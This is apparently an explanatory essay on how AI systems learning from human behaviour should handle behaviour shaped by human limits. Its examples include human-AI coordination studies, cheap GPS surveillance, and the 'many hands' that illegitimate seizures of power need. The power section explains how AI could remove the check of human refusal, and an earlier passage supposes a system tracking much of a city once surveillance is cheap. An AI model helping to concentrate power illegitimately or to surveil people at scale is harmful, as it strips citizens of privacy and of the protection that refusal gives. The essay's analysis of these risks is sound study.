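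The learner can look for signs that other people care how someone does something. A host might be offended if a guest skipped a bow, but colleagues would probably not mind if a clerk stopped retyping invoice numbers into a spreadsheet. These reactions are useful evidence, although people sometimes object to a change just because it is unfamiliar.

Sometimes an act has meaning because the person's time is limited. Suppose that half of someone's acquaintances care about them, and that writing a letter of condolence takes half an hour. Everyone who cares writes one, as do a tenth of the others. A letter then raises the probability that its sender cares from 50% to 91%. If an assistant can write an equally good letter in a second, everyone may send one, and a letter would then leave the probability at 50%.

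An assistant that spends half an hour on a condolence letter cannot give it the meaning it would have if a person had spent that time, because the assistant gives up nothing. Working slowly would only fake effort, so in such cases copying the inefficient act is no better than speeding it up. The assistant may do more good by reminding the person that a friend's mother has died and leaving the letter to them. One objection to preserving every signal of effort is that someone who finds writing difficult may care a great deal and still send nothing. An assistant's help would let that person send a letter they mean.

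### Working with people who have the limit

A machine that works with people may also need to account for human limits it doesn't share. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) showed this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, using a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it. They score as a team and can easily get in each other's way.

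The researchers trained some agents with copies of themselves and others with a model of human play made by behavioural cloning. Agents trained with copies of themselves scored very well together but much worse with people. Such an agent learns to rely on its partner choosing as it would. If it steps forward because its copy would have moved aside, but the person stays put, they block each other. Agents trained with the human model generally did better with people.

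The successful agents learned the best way to respond to someone who plays like a person, but did not play that way themselves. A good partner usually needs only to model a person's limits, not to share them. For example, a parent walking with a toddler has to know how fast the toddler can walk, but can still run to stop the toddler stepping into the road.

An agent can learn to work with people without a model of human play. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse and colleagues trained an agent with a varied group of artificial partners, including half-trained ones that still played badly. The agent worked well with people even though it had not learned from recordings of them. Agents may therefore need practice with partners of differing ability more than they need to copy human play.

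A more recent approach is to infer a particular partner's limits. In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a helper robot watches two other robots carry a rod or beam together. One has a fault that the helper doesn't know about, such as a joint that cannot turn fast enough. The helper then replaces the healthy robot and has to carry the object around obstacles with the faulty one.

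The helper can't tell what the faulty robot is able to do from its actions alone. If the robot never turned left, it may have been unable to, or it may not have needed to. The healthy robot may also have compensated for the fault so well that the object moved normally. Ye and colleagues therefore use the behaviour of both robots. For each possible fault, they calculate how likely the pair's actions would have been if both robots made softmax choices and each expected the other to do the same. The fault that best explains all the actions of both robots gets the highest probability.

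In the setting with two fixed robot arms, including the healthy robot's behaviour roughly halved the error in identifying the fault. The same would apply to people. If a colleague quietly corrects the clerk's late invoices every morning, the firm's payments will look fine, and the corrections may be the clearest sign that the clerk is tired.

The helper then plans its own movements freely, but assumes its partner can do only what the inferred fault allows. Ye and colleagues compared this approach with four others on the tasks with obstacles.

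| What the helper uses | Rod in two dimensions | Two fixed arms | Two arms on moving bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the fault | 51.9% | 0% | 25.9% |
| Behavioural cloning of the demonstrations | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The inferred fault | 92.6% | 85.2% | 63.0% |
| The true fault | 96.3% | 88.9% | 70.4% |

The figures are success rates. Cloning failed because the demonstrations contained no obstacles, so the movements that had suited the partner's fault no longer led to the goal. The helper needed to keep its knowledge of the partner rather than those movements.

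All the partners were simulated robots that chose their actions as the helper's model assumed. The helper also had the goal and a complete list of possible faults. People are less predictable, and their limits change. If a helper infers that a trainee cannot lift with the left arm and always plans to avoid using that arm, the trainee never gets a chance to show that it has recovered. A helper for people would need to test its estimate now and then, or ask the person.

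A learner should sometimes copy behaviour that a human limit has shaped. Programmers divide code into short functions with descriptive names because they cannot keep thousands of lines in mind. An assistant without this limit should still write short functions if people will have to check and repair its code. Similarly, a program that teaches people to solve a Rubik's cube should show them the longer method that they can remember, even if it can find a much shorter solution. This reason doesn't apply if nobody will ever read the code or learn the method, but developers should be cautious about assuming that, because people often need to read code most urgently when something has gone wrong.

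### Surveillance that used to be expensive

Other limits matter to people who are not working with the machine. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the US Supreme Court ruled against the government because police had physically interfered with a car by attaching a GPS device, which they used to track it for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by three other justices, agreed with the result but not the reasoning, which would not cover tracking by other means. He wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were practical. Watching someone for weeks took so many officers and vehicles that the police rarely did it.

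*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani, 2014) estimates the size of this change. By its figures, following a suspect secretly with a team of cars cost about $275 an hour, while tracking one with a GPS device for 28 days cost about $0.36 an hour. At those rates, four weeks of continuous tracking would cost about $184,800 with cars and $242 with the device. Bankston and Soltani proposed a rule of thumb that a new technique probably violates people's expectations of privacy if it makes surveillance ten times cheaper.

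Suppose an AI system learns whom to track from old police records, which show detectives following only a few suspects. If it uses the method that worked for the lamp, it infers how much the detectives valued tracking each person and then substitutes its own costs for theirs. A detective would have followed someone for four weeks only if the information seemed worth at least $184,800, but the system would track anyone whose information seemed worth more than $242, which could include a large share of the city.

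This system would have been right about the detectives' budget, but it lacks information about how much privacy is worth to the people it tracks. Detectives seldom had to weigh that value, because tracking someone was usually too expensive anyway, so their records contain little evidence of it. When a cost has limited behaviour as a rule would, removing the cost also removes the limit, and behaviour under the old cost may not show what the rule should be.

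A learner can reasonably copy the detectives' low rate of surveillance as a temporary measure, but the cost of surveillance is a poor substitute for a rule. High costs protected murderers as well as protesters, and a government willing to spend enough could still follow its critics. Alito thought that legislatures were best placed to balance privacy and public safety. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court set part of the rule itself, deciding that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a phone's location records. A system that follows an explicit rule of this kind no longer needs to copy the detectives' low rate of surveillance.

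### Power that needs many hands

Nobody can seize or keep power alone, so anyone who tries needs soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens to go along with it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell et al.) points out that, because of this limit, enough refusals can make a clearly illegitimate action impossible, and that AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse.

They therefore ask Claude to think of itself as one, or perhaps many, of the "many hands" that such attempts have needed. It should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, they suggest asking whether someone is gaining power openly and by a fair process, and whether courts, elections or a free press can hold that person to account. Helping with the most extreme attempts is on a short list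 of things Claude should never do. In other cases it has to use judgement, because people also seek power in ordinary and legitimate ways.

Askell and colleagues recognise that existing laws may not anticipate what AI makes possible. In those cases, Claude can consider what the existing checks protect against, such as officials abusing their power or escaping accountability. This replaces a limit with something that serves the same purpose. Claude doesn't have to work as slowly as a government department, but it should preserve the opportunity to refuse that existed because the work needed so many people.

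An AI model that replaces many people may not provide the same check, because people can refuse independently of each other. Suppose a plan needs 100 people and fails if at least ten refuse. If each has a 20% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the plan fails 99.8% of the time. If 100 copies of one AI model replace them and all make the same decision, the plan fails only 20% of the time. To provide as much protection as the 100 people, the model would have to refuse 99.8% of the time. Askell and colleagues similarly note that an AI system's errors can repeat across many conversations. A model that refused reliably could be a stronger check than people, but whoever controls its training might be able to remove that check all at once.

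Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, objects that the constitution does not apply where it may matter most. Anthropic states in the preface that it wrote the constitution for general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Anthropic also told *TIME* that it would not necessarily train models for the US military on the same document. When the Department of Defense demanded unrestricted use of Claude in February 2026, Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Abiri points out that these restrictions came from a contract, so the constitution's passage on refusal played no part.

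Abiri's broader objection is that a company has decided when a refusal is legitimate, although the public never gave it that authority. Soldiers and officials used to make that decision individually. The objection is a good argument for laws and public oversight, which Abiri wants. But it does not show that AI systems should comply in the meantime, because building them to carry out every order also settles the question, in favour of whoever gives the orders.

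### Limits that people would keep

Institutions depend on human limits, and people also build parts of their lives around them. People rest because they get tired, but many also value an evening or a day each week when nobody expects them to work. People give special care to their own family and friends partly because they have limited time and know little about strangers. Yet many parents would put their own child first even if they could help every child in the city.

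The learner can usefully ask whether people would keep the behaviour if the limit were lifted. If the clerk no longer got tired, they would probably not want to keep paying invoices without reading them, but they might still want free evenings. The actual clerk can answer this question, so it does not require the perfectly rational inner self that critics of preference purification doubt exists.

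Even when people clearly value a behaviour shaped by a limit, a machine should not necessarily copy it. Someone who values having Sundays off wants an assistant that keeps working that day but doesn't arrange calls for them just because it can. Whether it is right to favour one's family also depends on one's role. A family's assistant can reasonably book that family's dental appointments first, but a hospital's scheduling system should not favour the relatives of staff, even if its records show that receptionists always did.

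People may also be wrong about what they would keep. When anaesthesia became available in the 1840s, some doctors defended the pain of childbirth as natural and useful, a view that is rare now that relief is common. Someone who has never had an alternative may praise a limit in order to live with it. People can also make the opposite mistake, such as giving up a shared mealtime to save an hour and later missing the company.

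It helps to look at people who no longer face the limit. If people who can afford a cook still make dinner for their friends, cooking for friends is probably more than a way to save money, though wealthy people may not be typical. An assistant can also make the change temporary, for example by taking over the cooking plans for a month, keeping the old routine easy to restore, and then asking whether the household wants it back.
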